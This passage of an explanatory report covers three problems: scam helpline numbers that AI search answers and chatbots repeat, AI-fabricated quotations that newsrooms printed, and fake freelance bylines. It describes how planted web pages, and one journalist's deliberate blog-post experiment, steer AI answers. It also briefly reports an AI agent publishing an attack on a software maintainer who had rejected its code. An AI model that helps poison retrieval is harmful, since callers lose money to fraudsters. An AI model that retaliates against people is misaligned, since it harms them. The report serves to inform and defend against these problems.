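Ordinary retrieval then brings these pages to the model. Ten posts by one fraudster can look like ten independent sources, and a hacked university page benefits from the university's good reputation. A person who saw that page might wonder why a university was publishing an airline's phone number. The AI answer shows only a company name, a number and perhaps a small link, so the reader doesn't see most of the reasons to doubt the number.

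Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Of the answers that included risky sites, such as copies of real retailers' shops, 57% recommended the site, 34% showed it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper away. Warnings could be even rarer for fraudsters' phone numbers, since a fake shop at least has a web address and a page to check.

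Aurascape, which sells AI security products, published the most detailed public investigation of planted numbers in December 2025. Its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number and got a scam call centre's number, labelled as the official hotline. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same American number, described as "commonly used". An AI Overview gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, along with step-by-step booking instructions. The press release doesn't name the assistant, but Gizmodo mentions Perplexity, an AI search engine, in its report on the findings.

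Aurascape advises companies to monitor which AI tools their employees use, and it sells that kind of monitoring, so it has an obvious interest in making the threat sound large and new. It believes this was the first real campaign of its kind, although four months earlier the Post had shown one number presented as belonging to several cruise lines. But the core finding is easy to check, because the numbers Aurascape tested did not belong to the airlines, and The Points Guy and the Israeli researchers later described much the same pattern.

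In several of Aurascape's tests, the AI gave the correct phone number but took other material from pages that contained scam numbers. Qi Deng, the company's lead researcher, takes this as a warning that the false numbers will eventually appear in answers. It could equally be evidence that the systems often choose correctly from bad material. Checking only the final number would not reveal that the AI had used those pages.

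Deng also says that this is "not the model hallucinating a random phone number", and the calls support him. A number invented by a model will nearly always belong to nobody or to a stranger. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes what looks like an invented number. The husband of Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, kept getting voicemails about erratic drivers because Google's AI was giving out his number as the Salem police line. His number appeared nowhere else on the internet, so Mitchell concluded that the AI had made it up. Rivlin, by contrast, reached someone who knew the price of a shuttle in Venice, which would be very unlikely if the number were random.

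### One blog post about hot dogs

In early 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how little planted content it takes to influence an AI answer. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an article ranking technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to anyone who asked. He describes the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

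He did the same with traffic police who are good at hula-hooping and invented the officers as well. During the interview, the host searched for them and got an AI Overview about Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directs traffic with hoops.

Google responded to the hot-dog test by saying that such searches are unrealistic, which seems fair for hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's own data showed essentially no interest in the topic, so Germain had no competition. One blog post would probably not displace an airline's real phone number, which already appears on the airline's website and in many other places. Fraudsters repeat their numbers across many sites, which suggests that they have also found a single post is not enough.

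Other attempts have had mixed results. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the AI kept naming Germain. He thinks his lead came from his BBC article explaining the hoax and a few other blog posts, all of which repeated the claim while calling it false. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more systematic test, in which researchers posted invented material on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited one made-up concept within a week, but the tools did not pick up most of the other topics.

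Google's defence is weaker for phone numbers, because a search can be unusual and still realistic. Google gave the Post a similar answer about Rivlin's case, saying that its results work well for common customer service searches and that it was working on "rarer queries like these". Few people type "24 hours usa" after the name of a cruise line or ask how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest ticket, but people do have these problems, and they often search because the official route has failed. Rivlin couldn't find the number in the app, the number on Hannon's tickets didn't work, and Swiggy has no customer service number.

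In 2024, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, blamed some absurd AI Overviews on an "information gap", meaning that the web held too little serious material on the question. Android Central, which cites her explanation, doesn't think the scam numbers quite fit it. The Swiggy numbers do, because Swiggy has no number for customers to call, and a system that looks for one on web pages will find only wrong ones.

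### What the AI summary adds to an old fraud

Ovide (2024) reported in the Washington Post on fake customer service numbers in ordinary Google results, a year before the same newspaper wrote about Rivlin. The article links to earlier cases, including a couple who called a fake Southwest Airlines number while trying to escape the Maui wildfires, a police warning about fake bank hotlines in Google Search, and a customer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase who lost $100,000 in 20 minutes.

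The older version of the fraud continues. *Online Scams* (2025), from the Indian fact-checking site Fact Crescendo, describes a man from Thane who lost Rs 480,000 (a little over $5,000) after looking up an airline's helpline to get a refund. In another case, a father and daughter lost Rs 90,000. Fact Crescendo warns about numbers in Google Search and on Google Maps, but doesn't attribute these losses to AI answers.

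The fraud can work without an AI answer. Rivlin might not have been safer without one, because the same false number was on the web and he might well have found it in the ordinary results. Blumenthal, who calls manipulating the new systems "like shooting sitting ducks", also says the techniques are 30 years old.

The AI summary may still make things worse. The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers* argues that a single combined answer removes the small pauses in which people used to compare sources. Germain notes that readers who saw him rank himself first on his own website might suspect bias, but an AI Overview presents the same ranking as if it came from Google. He adds that the link, when there is one, sometimes leads to a page that doesn't contain the information. Search specialists also told him that AI answers are vulnerable to tricks that search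 engines had already learned to resist.

Chatbots can also vouch for a fraudulent number when someone tries to check it. Willison (2024) describes a man who had found a supposed Facebook helpline and asked Meta's chatbot, inside Facebook Messenger, whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. A list of search results could have contained the same number, but it would not have assured him that it was real.

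These case reports don't measure how much harm AI answers add. That would require comparing the same searches with and without AI answers, including how many people went on to call. Even the share of phone numbers that AI answers get wrong is uncertain. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, gives one estimate.

### Google's protections

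Google described its defences a few months before Rivlin made his call. In *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, Courington (2025) says that Search has a feature for showing official customer service details, that Google has long blocked adverts for third-party technical support, and that its Chrome browser now uses a small AI model on the user's device to detect dangerous sites. She advises people to take contact details from packaging or contracts and always to verify phone numbers. The advice is sensible, and Royal Caribbean says that its invoices show its number, but the advice would not have helped Hannon, whose tickets had a number that no longer worked.

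In May 2025, Google said it had seen a large increase in people impersonating airline customer service and had cut these scams in Search by more than 80%, according to a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Stops 20X More Scammy Pages With Better AI* (2025). Google may well have removed most of them, but the figure covers Search in general, with no separate result for AI Overviews. It also doesn't show how many scams remained, because an 80% cut after a large increase could leave as many as there were before the increase.

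After the Post's enquiries, Google said it had "taken action" on several of the numbers. OpenAI said many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answers seemed to have been removed, and that its information can take time to update afterwards. The Israeli researchers say AI answers still draw on stored copies of deleted posts, while thousands of new posts appear every day.

In 2026 Google extended its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports progress on one kind of manipulation: AI Overviews now cite articles in which a company ranks its own product first 38% less. But a false helpline on a hacked website is probably harder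 to recognise than these articles, which companies publish under their own names.

Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, told the Post that a simpler fix would be to stop showing AI Overviews when people search for a business's phone number. That would have covered Rivlin's search, but it might not have covered the one about the misspelled Southwest ticket, which didn't ask for a phone number. Ray also gave Germain the tip that led to his experiment, so these reports are less independent than they look.

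Ray and Blumenthal also want Google to take business details only from the vetted databases it already has. This would protect both searches if the rule applied to every phone number in every answer. It would work less well for businesses missing from the databases. The entries would also have to be correct, and Fact Crescendo's warning about Google Maps suggests that business listings are not always safe. For Swiggy, the database would need to record that no helpline exists.

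### Who is responsible

The technology companies' replies, as reported in Globes, are narrower than the denial of liability in its headline. Google told the Israeli researchers that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who find security flaws. That reply concerns eligibility for a reward, not Google's legal liability to victims. Some of the impersonated companies said they were neither responsible for fixing the problem nor able to fix it, since nobody had broken into their systems.

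OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary from one query to the next. They do vary, but that is a poor reason to dismiss a false phone number, since people who get the number and call it can lose money even if most answers omit it. If one answer in 20 contains the number, a single retest will miss it 95% of the time, while 60 independent retests have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

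American law may treat an AI answer differently from a list of links. Section 230 generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Germain, a journalist, thinks Google could be responsible for an AI Overview in a way it wasn't before, because the company itself is addressing the reader. Google could presumably respond that the answer only repeated a false number from someone else's post. Germain cites no ruling on a scam number.

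Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The ruling offers Rivlin only limited help, because the Air Canada customer was dealing with the airline about its own fares, while Rivlin was using Google to reach a different company and a fraudster had supplied the false information.

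OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) is an entry in a database of AI incidents collected from news reports, not an official finding against Google. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's view.

The cost often falls on whoever handled the payment. Rivlin got his charges reversed, and American Express stopped Hannon's. Couch-Friedman says that banks and card companies sometimes accept the loss because a long investigation would cost them more, but are becoming less willing to refund customers. Rivlin mostly blamed the criminals and himself, while the Post's columnist, who had seen many versions of the same trick, largely blamed Google.

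## Case reports: invented quotations and facts in journalists' work

The journalism cases are better documented than those from spreadsheets and search, probably because the person misquoted can deny the quotation in public and readers can look for the words in the source. Someone who calls a fraudster's number from a search summary usually discovers the mistake alone. In several of the journalism cases, the journalist or newspaper has explained how the false words got from the tool into print. These explanations are useful, but the people giving them have a reason to present the mistake in the most forgivable way.

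### A paraphrase in a reporter's notes

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting tool. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent, and the agent's account had then published an attack on him. He described this on his blog, which the story claimed to quote. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of the quotes, that the boundary between human intent and machine output "will grow harder to trace", but the blog contains no such sentence.

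Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took responsibility. He was ill and rushing to add material from Shambaugh's new post to an existing draft. According to his account in *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026), he tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool's content rules blocked the post because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes, which he then put in the draft as a quotation.

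Edwards was right to start by asking for exact words, but he didn't compare the quotes in his notes with the blog post. He had just copied that post, so searching it for a few words from each quote would have taken perhaps a minute. The story had a second author, Kyle Orland, but co-authors don't necessarily check each other's notes.

Shambaugh updated his blog to say that he had never spoken to Ars Technica and had not said or written the quotes. The site took the story down later the same Friday, within hours of publishing it. That Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a retraction, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site later fired Edwards.

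Fisher said that Edwards had broken a rule against publishing AI-generated material without a label. The quotes did break that rule, but Edwards says humans wrote the text of the article, and he seems to have believed the quotes were Shambaugh's. A reporter can break such a rule unknowingly if AI text enters through his notes, which is presumably why the site later wrote a rule about note-taking.

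### Fifteen posts out of 53

Peter Vandermeersch repeatedly skipped the same comparison. He had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and then chief executive of the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis. In 2025 he became the group's fellow for journalism and society, and he wrote a Substack newsletter about journalism. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini to summarise long reports, trusted the summaries, and wrote his posts from them.

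Menno van den Bos, a freelancer reporting for NRC, found quotes he couldn't verify in 15 of the 53 posts, or 28%. Unverified quotes aren't necessarily false, but seven of the people quoted told NRC that they had not made the statements, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch the day NRC published its findings.

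Emily Bell of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism was one of the people he misquoted. She writes in *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that he attributed quotes to eight people as if they came from a special issue of the magazine. None of the eight appeared in it. Bell co-hosts a related podcast, but she had not said the words there or, as far as she could tell, anywhere else. When she searched for a remark she might have made about "immersive knowledge", Google's AI Overview directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject.

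Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. Bell replied that there was nothing to paraphrase, and she seems to be right about the quotes from the special issue. Removing the quotation marks would have fixed a loose rewording of something Bell had said, but these posts would still have attributed to her a view she had never expressed.

Vandermeersch was partly responsible for the delay. He admitted that he had noticed AI-generated quotes in two articles late in 2025 and had not corrected them, at least two months before NRC's report in March 2026. Van den Bos had contacted the Tow Center early that month, after becoming suspicious of the post about the special issue.

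### A reader looks up a speech

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published a story about Canadian prime minister Mark Carney securing a majority government after several Conservatives joined his Liberal Party. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. He had supposedly called the defectors "turncoats" in a March speech and told them to resign that night and stand in by-elections the next day.

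The Times explained the error in a statement to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine (Cyca, 2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*). Stevis-Gridneff had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned a link to a video of a speech and what appeared to be quotes transcribed from it. The supposed transcript was a summary that the model had written and formatted as quotation.

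The tool had linked to a video that would have exposed the error, but the reporter didn't watch it. A video takes longer to check than a blog post because a reporter can't search it for a phrase without captions or a transcript. The link may also have made the reporter less wary of the invented quote than if it had come with no source.

The next day a reader called Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff's Bluesky post about the story. Iris had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the quote. The Times corrected the story on 1 May, 16 days after the reply. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quote had by then also appeared in print, on page A7. A spokesperson told The Walrus that the correction was late because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. If so, the check took a day at most, and the rest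 of the delay occurred because Iris posted the result where nobody at the paper was looking.

The correction replaced the quote with one from an April speech, in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove members of Parliament who switch parties. He did not call such members turncoats in that speech, according to the editors' note reproduced in Willison (2026). The invented quote was ruder and also changed his position from proposing a power for voters to demanding immediate resignations.

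### Quotes from an article the tool never received

In 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about a report by the country's economic advisers on whether it pays better to purify drinking water or to ban pesticides. The article cited three experts. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, could not find two of them, and the third was a real researcher who had not spoken to Berlingske. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, reports that Berlingske discovered the fabrications after Information's journalist got in touch. By 27 May, Berlingske had suspended the journalist who wrote the article.

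Tobitt explains that the author had used an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier Berlingske article, but that article was not in the material the tool received. The tool produced quotes anyway, much as Excel's COPILOT function returned a total for numbers it had never received. A newsroom can easily prevent this error by having the software reject any request to summarise a document when none is attached. That check can't prevent the other cases, because Edwards and Vandermeersch did give their tools the text.

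Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotes. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the author had broken two rules, one that bars AI from writing articles and one that requires a journalist to work through whatever the tools produce. The paper arranged for an outside consultant to review the author's other articles. This is a sensible precaution because, in the Vandermeersch case, the post that first looked suspicious turned out to be one of 15.

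Berlingske belongs to the Norwegian group Amedia. In the same month, another Amedia title, Nettavisen, printed an invented quote about plastic ketchup packets in an article on European Union rules for single-use plastic. It attributed the quote to Anja Bakken Riise, former leader of the environmental organisation Framtiden i våre hender ("The Future in Our Hands"). The organisation complained, and the journalist admitted that the quote was an AI hodgepodge. Nettavisen deleted the quote the same day, but several other Amedia newspapers published it afterwards.

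Norway's press council, the PFU, ruled against Nettavisen on 28 October 2026 for failing to check its information. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Nettavisen felt i PFU for KI-generert sitat*, says the council found the error too serious for the quick correction to make up for it. The council also said that press ethics do not distinguish between content from people and content from AI. It criticised what happened at the other papers, but held that each editor is responsible for correcting their own publication.

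### What editing did and didn't catch

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included nonexistent books attributed to real authors. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used an AI agent to create the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The Sun-Times said it had published the supplement containing the list without review by its editorial team and without telling readers that another company had made it. Looking up one of the false titles in a library catalogue would have revealed a problem.

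That same month, the Danish newspaper Politiken ran a fact box beside a feature about an author, with mistakes about his prizes and books. The paper had a tool for making fact boxes from its own archive. According to the editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, someone used an open AI tool instead, and the paper skipped its fact-checking step before printing the result. Politiken's published correction is a little confusing about which tool was used, since it linked the errors to tests of new tools based on the archive.

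The cases in which people did review the text are more worrying. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI and truth, went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but still came out in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotes. Five days after publication, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the New York Times, called to ask for the source of a quote attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. He also asked about a quote attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it. The story was on the paper's front page two days after his call.

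Rosenbaum (2026) gives his own account in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. He used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the book. He says dead links and false reference numbers were easy to catch, but some of the errors that read smoothly survived. He also says that the AI "fixed" some quotes during editing. If so, a quote could have passed an early check and been changed in a later edit, so quotes have to be compared with the source after the last pass through a model. His essay also quotes ChatGPT on OpenAI's position on truth, which is an odd source for a company's views, especially in an essay about AI errors.

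Editors read for sense, style and consistency, and the invented quotes in these cases passed on all three. A fact-checker instead asks for the source of each quote. The book failed this kind of check at Mullin's first question.

The technology site CNET provided a rare count of errors that remained after human editing. In November 2022 it began testing an AI tool that drafted short explainers on personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. After outsiders pointed out errors in one story, CNET checked all 77 stories and corrected 41 (53%). Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said that only a small number needed substantial correction, and that other problems included incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language.

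The 53% correction rate is easy to misuse because it includes trivial faults, it comes from a tool that is now four years old, and CNET didn't publish a matching audit of stories that people had written unaided. It is fairer to say that in 41 cases an editor let through something that the site later thought worth correcting. Transposed numbers also seem more serious than Guglielmo implied, because readers came to those pages for advice about money.

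Review by the original reporters can fail too. The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI tool to turn its reporters' stories into versions for different audiences. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a version in the Sacramento Bee in which one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused a politician. The original reporters had reviewed this version and missed the mistake. McClatchy removed the line without a correction. An executive said that the review had confirmed the article was factual, and that the line was removed for clarity because it was not clear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Readers could hardly have caught the mistake, since they had no access to the interviews.

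### Who finds the errors

Outsiders made most of these discoveries, as was already the case in 2024. That year, the Cody Enterprise, a small Wyoming newspaper, found AI-generated quotes in seven stories by a reporter who had worked there for two months. Fortune (2024) reports that the paper began its review after a journalist from the rival Powell Tribune came to see the reporter and his editor. The reporter said he had never intentionally tried to misquote anybody.

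The known cases probably lean towards famous speakers and striking words, because outsiders can only find errors in what they happen to check. Iris was interested enough in Canadian politics to look up a month of speeches, and Van den Bos went through 53 newsletters. People will rarely check a dull, plausible quote from a council official that thoroughly. Cyca also points out that a misquoted source may not want to challenge a powerful newspaper.

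### What newsrooms changed

Two years before the Ars Technica retraction, Nieman Lab (2024) reported that a Newsweek editor would encourage reporters to use a tool like ChatGPT to summarise long or complex documents. Ars Technica's updated rules forbid reporters to use AI to generate, extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, whether as a direct quote, a paraphrase or a description of someone's views. Reporters must work directly from interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents.

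This is the strictest rule for staff reporters described here, and it addresses what went wrong. It would have stopped Edwards at his first step, before the extraction tool returned a refusal. It would also have applied to Vandermeersch's proposal to call the quotes paraphrases.

Other newsrooms leave more to the reporter's judgement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* treats AI output as unvetted source material and requires editors to apply their usual oversight to it. The New York Times has a much stricter rule for freelancers than for staff. Its standards editor repeated the freelance rule in a May 2026 memo, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*.

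| Newsroom | Rule | Quotes taken from an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | No AI to generate, extract or summarise material attributed to a named source | Banned, even as paraphrase |
| New York Times, freelancers | Submit nothing that AI has generated, modified or enhanced, or that has gone into an AI tool | Banned |
| New York Times, staff | Begin with facts that journalists have vetted; editors review the result | Unclear |
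| Berlingske | No AI for producing articles directly; research and summaries allowed where appropriate | Possible, once a journalist has worked through them |
| Quanta Magazine | Treat AI output as unvetted source material | Possible, after human review |

The entry for the Times's staff is unclear because the spokesperson declined to tell The Walrus whether AI-generated text may appear in articles if someone has checked it. Read literally, the staff rule requires beginning with vetted facts, so it already prohibited asking a tool what Poilievre had said. But in their note, the editors blamed only the failure to check the tool's answer, which suggests that the paper accepts this kind of search.

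The Times sent the memo to freelancers less than two weeks after the correction, although a staff member had made the error. The paper said the memo and the correction were unrelated. Cyca considers the treatment unequal because the paper stopped working with Alex Preston, a freelance reviewer whose AI tool had put language from a Guardian review into his draft, but published a correction that she thought minimised the bureau chief's invented quote. She argues that a bureau chief's habits matter more than a freelancer's because other journalists follow them.

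The Sun-Times now requires licensed material to meet its editorial standards and identifies that material clearly to readers. Politiken told its staff that it was reviewing its AI guidelines.

### Whether this use can be made safe

Mediahuis's chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, defended the group's policy after suspending Vandermeersch. He said the group had strict rules requiring diligence, human oversight and transparency, and that Vandermeersch had not followed them. Jensen said much the same about Berlingske, and Kestler about Politiken. On this view, the rules are sound and need only be enforced. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) is based on a similar idea, that journalists remain responsible for everything they publish and should try to verify what AI produces.

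Fintan O'Toole, a columnist at the Irish Times, drew the opposite conclusion from the Vandermeersch case. As Bell summarises him, there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this type of journalism. He suspects the search for one is really a search for ways to cut jobs and raise profits. Bell puts the blame further back, on publishers who believed technology companies' offers of help. She also thinks blaming a chatbot leaves little accountability. Cyca would object to the practice even if the models stopped making things up, because she thinks reporters should find out for themselves what happened.

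O'Toole's suspicion about motives may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether the checks can work. The list of people who failed to make them is a better argument for his side. Edwards covered AI for a living, Vandermeersch had run a national newspaper, and Stevis-Gridneff was a bureau chief. If they didn't check their quotations against the source, telling everyone else to be diligent seems unlikely to be enough. But the list contains only failures. Nobody has counted the reporters who used an AI summary, went back to the source and printed the right words, and there may be many of them.

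A lot depends on whether checking takes less time than the tool saves. For a quote from a written document it surely does, because a text search takes seconds. Cyca describes how journalists use transcription software. They know not to trust the automatic transcript word for word, so they use it to find the right part of the recording and then transcribe that part by hand. A reporter could use a language model the same way, asking where in a report the director discusses costs, then opening that page and copying the words from it, so that no generated text enters the notes as a quotation.

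Cyca would probably reject the comparison, since she sees generative AI as different in kind from speech recognition. She is right that it fails differently, because a summary can leave out the most important passage, and searching for exact words won't reveal the omission. A newsroom leader told CJR they hoped to use AI to summarize council and school board meetings that no reporter attends, and have a reporter make calls about anything that looked important. Omissions matter less for those meetings, which would otherwise get no coverage, than for documents a reporter would have read.

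In Norway, the debate is now about whether strict rules make people hide their use of AI. In *KI-skam kan gjøre journalistikken mindre åpen* ("AI shame can make journalism less open"), Vold (2026), together with Håvard Wannebo and Kaja Distad, argues that journalists must be free to write and rework text with AI, including whole paragraphs. They think that measuring a journalist's independence by counting AI-generated words will lead to more shame and less openness. Wannebo, who sits on the press council, still takes false quotes seriously, and said during the Nettavisen hearing that many people should take note of the case.

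The dispute began over commentary. In *Trenger verken Aftenposten eller Nettavisen lesernes tillit?*, Trædal (2026) attacks Aftenposten's editor, Trine Eilertsen, for calling the use of AI in opinion pieces a "marginal debate", and argues that newspapers depend on readers' trust. Drafting a column with AI is different from printing invented words in a news report, and a newsroom can allow one while punishing the other, though Trædal may be right about trust.

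The worry about concealment applies to Ars Technica's ban, because an editor can't see what a reporter pasted into a chatbot. A reporter who has broken the rule also has a new reason to keep quiet when a quote looks doubtful. Vandermeersch kept quiet for months even though his employer allowed AI under supervision. Editors can also ask for the page, recording or timestamp behind each quote before publication, which doesn't rely on reporters to confess. This takes more of their time than a ban, but it works whichever tool the reporter used and would also catch quotes the reporter made up without AI.

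## Case reports: invented writers and fabricated articles

AI tools misled Benj Edwards and the other reporters who printed invented quotations. Other false articles get into print because someone deliberately misleads an editor, using, or probably using, a language model to write the pitch, the emails and the article. A model that is asked for a feature about a town that doesn't exist, with quotes from its residents, and writes one is following instructions, not malfunctioning. The editor's mistake is to trust a stranger without checking who they are or whether the interviews took place.

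Many of these articles carry a fake byline, the name of someone who doesn't exist or who didn't write the piece. A fake byline doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, and for several of the articles nobody has established whether one did. An editor usually doesn't need to settle that question, because a story is unpublishable if the people in it never spoke to the writer.

### Margaux Blanchard

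From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelancer who called herself Margaux Blanchard. The best known was a feature in the technology magazine Wired that May, about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft. It quoted Jessica Hu, supposedly a 34-year-old officiant in Chicago known for conducting weddings on streaming and chat platforms. *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that no such officiant appears to exist. Mashable and Fast Company had followed up the story with their own pieces.

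A name, an age and a city make a quote look as if it came from an interview. They also give a fact-checker something to look up, and an officiant with a public following should be easy to find. But Wired did not properly fact-check the story, and no senior editor gave it a final read, although the magazine says first-time contributors should generally get both. Tobitt quotes Wired's explanation at length in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Wired said the pitch was ideal for the magazine and the writer answered editing notes promptly and amicably.

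A few days after publication, Blanchard couldn't supply enough information for Wired's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the story through two AI-text detectors, which both classified it as probably human-written. The staff looked closely at the story's details only after that, and Wired retracted it two weeks after publishing it. Wired was lucky that the payment problem raised suspicion, since a fraudster with a suitable bank account would have had no reason to ask for PayPal.

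Wired told readers only that the article did not meet its editorial standards. It didn't explain what had happened until August, after Press Gazette published its investigation. By then the latest issue of Index on Censorship, a magazine about free expression, contained a Blanchard article on journalists in Guatemala, and editors were still receiving pitches under that name. A franker note in May might have warned some of them.

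Blanchard was exposed after she pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, editor of Dispatch, a new publication for long reported features. The story was about "Gravemont", a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Furedi found nothing about it online and asked how she had heard of it. She replied that Gravemont didn't advertise itself, and that she had pieced the story together from public records requests, former trainees and a retired miner. When he asked to see the records requests, she ignored the question but said she would like five to seven days there and a fee of £500. The town does not exist, and Furedi alerted Press Gazette.

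Her explanation for the missing evidence was fluent, and Furedi said it could seem very convincing. A language model can write such an explanation for any gap in the evidence. Asking to see the records requests was a better test because each request goes to a named office on a particular date, and an editor can check with that office.

Another editor, who stayed anonymous, caught Blanchard by accident. The editor turned down a vague pitch from her and made up an example of the kind of source the magazine wanted. Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included an interview with the made-up source.

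### Business Insider's personal essays

Business Insider published two first-person essays by Blanchard within two days in April, one about remote work and one about having a first child at 45. It took both down within three hours of Press Gazette's enquiry on 19 August and began checking its other contributors. On 2 September it removed 38 more pieces, according to a Washington Post report excerpted on Slashdot. In a staff memo reproduced in *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025), editor-in-chief Jamie Heller said the pieces were removed because of concerns about the authors' identity or veracity, and that no news articles or videos had the problem.

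The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* gives the fullest account of what was wrong with the essays, covering 34 of them. "Nate Giovanni" included London, a city, in a list of memorable countries he had visited. "Tim Stevensen" had two daughters and a son in one essay and only sons four months later. A photo supposedly of him with his daughters showed another man, who had written for a British newspaper about his step-daughters. "Amarilis J. Yera" described a house near Houston that she said she had bought for $245,000 in 2019, but the picture showed a new house in Dallas, on sale that summer for $379,000.

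A first-person essay often has no interviewees for a fact-checker to call, which may be why so many of the removed pieces took that form. Simpler checks could still have caught them. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, exposed the pictures of the house and the family, and reading an author's essays side by side showed that details about the author's children changed between essays.

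Whether a model wrote the essays is unclear. The Daily Beast's detection software did not mark them as AI-written word for word, and a human liar could also have produced the odd phrases and impossible biographies. Roush (2025), in *Digging into the fake Business Insider bylines*, notes that The Washington Post's reporters tried to reach the authors and got denials and contradictory explanations. A company source told The Daily Beast that the site publishes around 70,000 articles a year, which would make the deleted ones a tiny share. That comparison understates the problem a little, because only personal essays were affected and the site must publish far fewer of those.

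Business Insider pays $200 to $300 for a personal essay, and Naked Politics, a British site for young people, paid Blanchard £75. These fees are modest, but a writer who does no reporting can sell many articles in the time an honest one takes to finish a single feature.

### Victoria Goldiee

In late September 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto online magazine The Local, asked freelancers for story ideas about the privatisation of health care. Victoria Goldiee sent the most promising reply. She proposed a piece on "membership medicine", listed three respected Canadian publications she had written for, and quoted a Toronto doctor, Danielle Martin, whom she said she had interviewed. The magazine assigned her the story.

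Hune-Brown then searched for Goldiee's name with the Canadian publications and found nothing. Martin had never heard of her. When Hune-Brown asked for clippings, Goldiee linked to a newsletter from The Walrus that she claimed to write. It did not carry her byline, and the magazine confirmed that she had nothing to do with it.

He then emailed people quoted in articles Goldiee had already published. Elaine Sutherland, a retired law professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, replied that the words were not hers and that, as far as she could recall, she had never spoken to Goldiee. Juliet Pinto, a communications professor whom Goldiee had described as a professor of psychology, hadn't spoken to her either. An article in the design magazine Dwell, about furnishing the neglected corners of a room, quoted ten leading designers and architects from around the world. Dwell's rates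 start at 50 cents a word, which is little pay for ten such interviews, and several of the people quoted said they had never talked to Goldiee.

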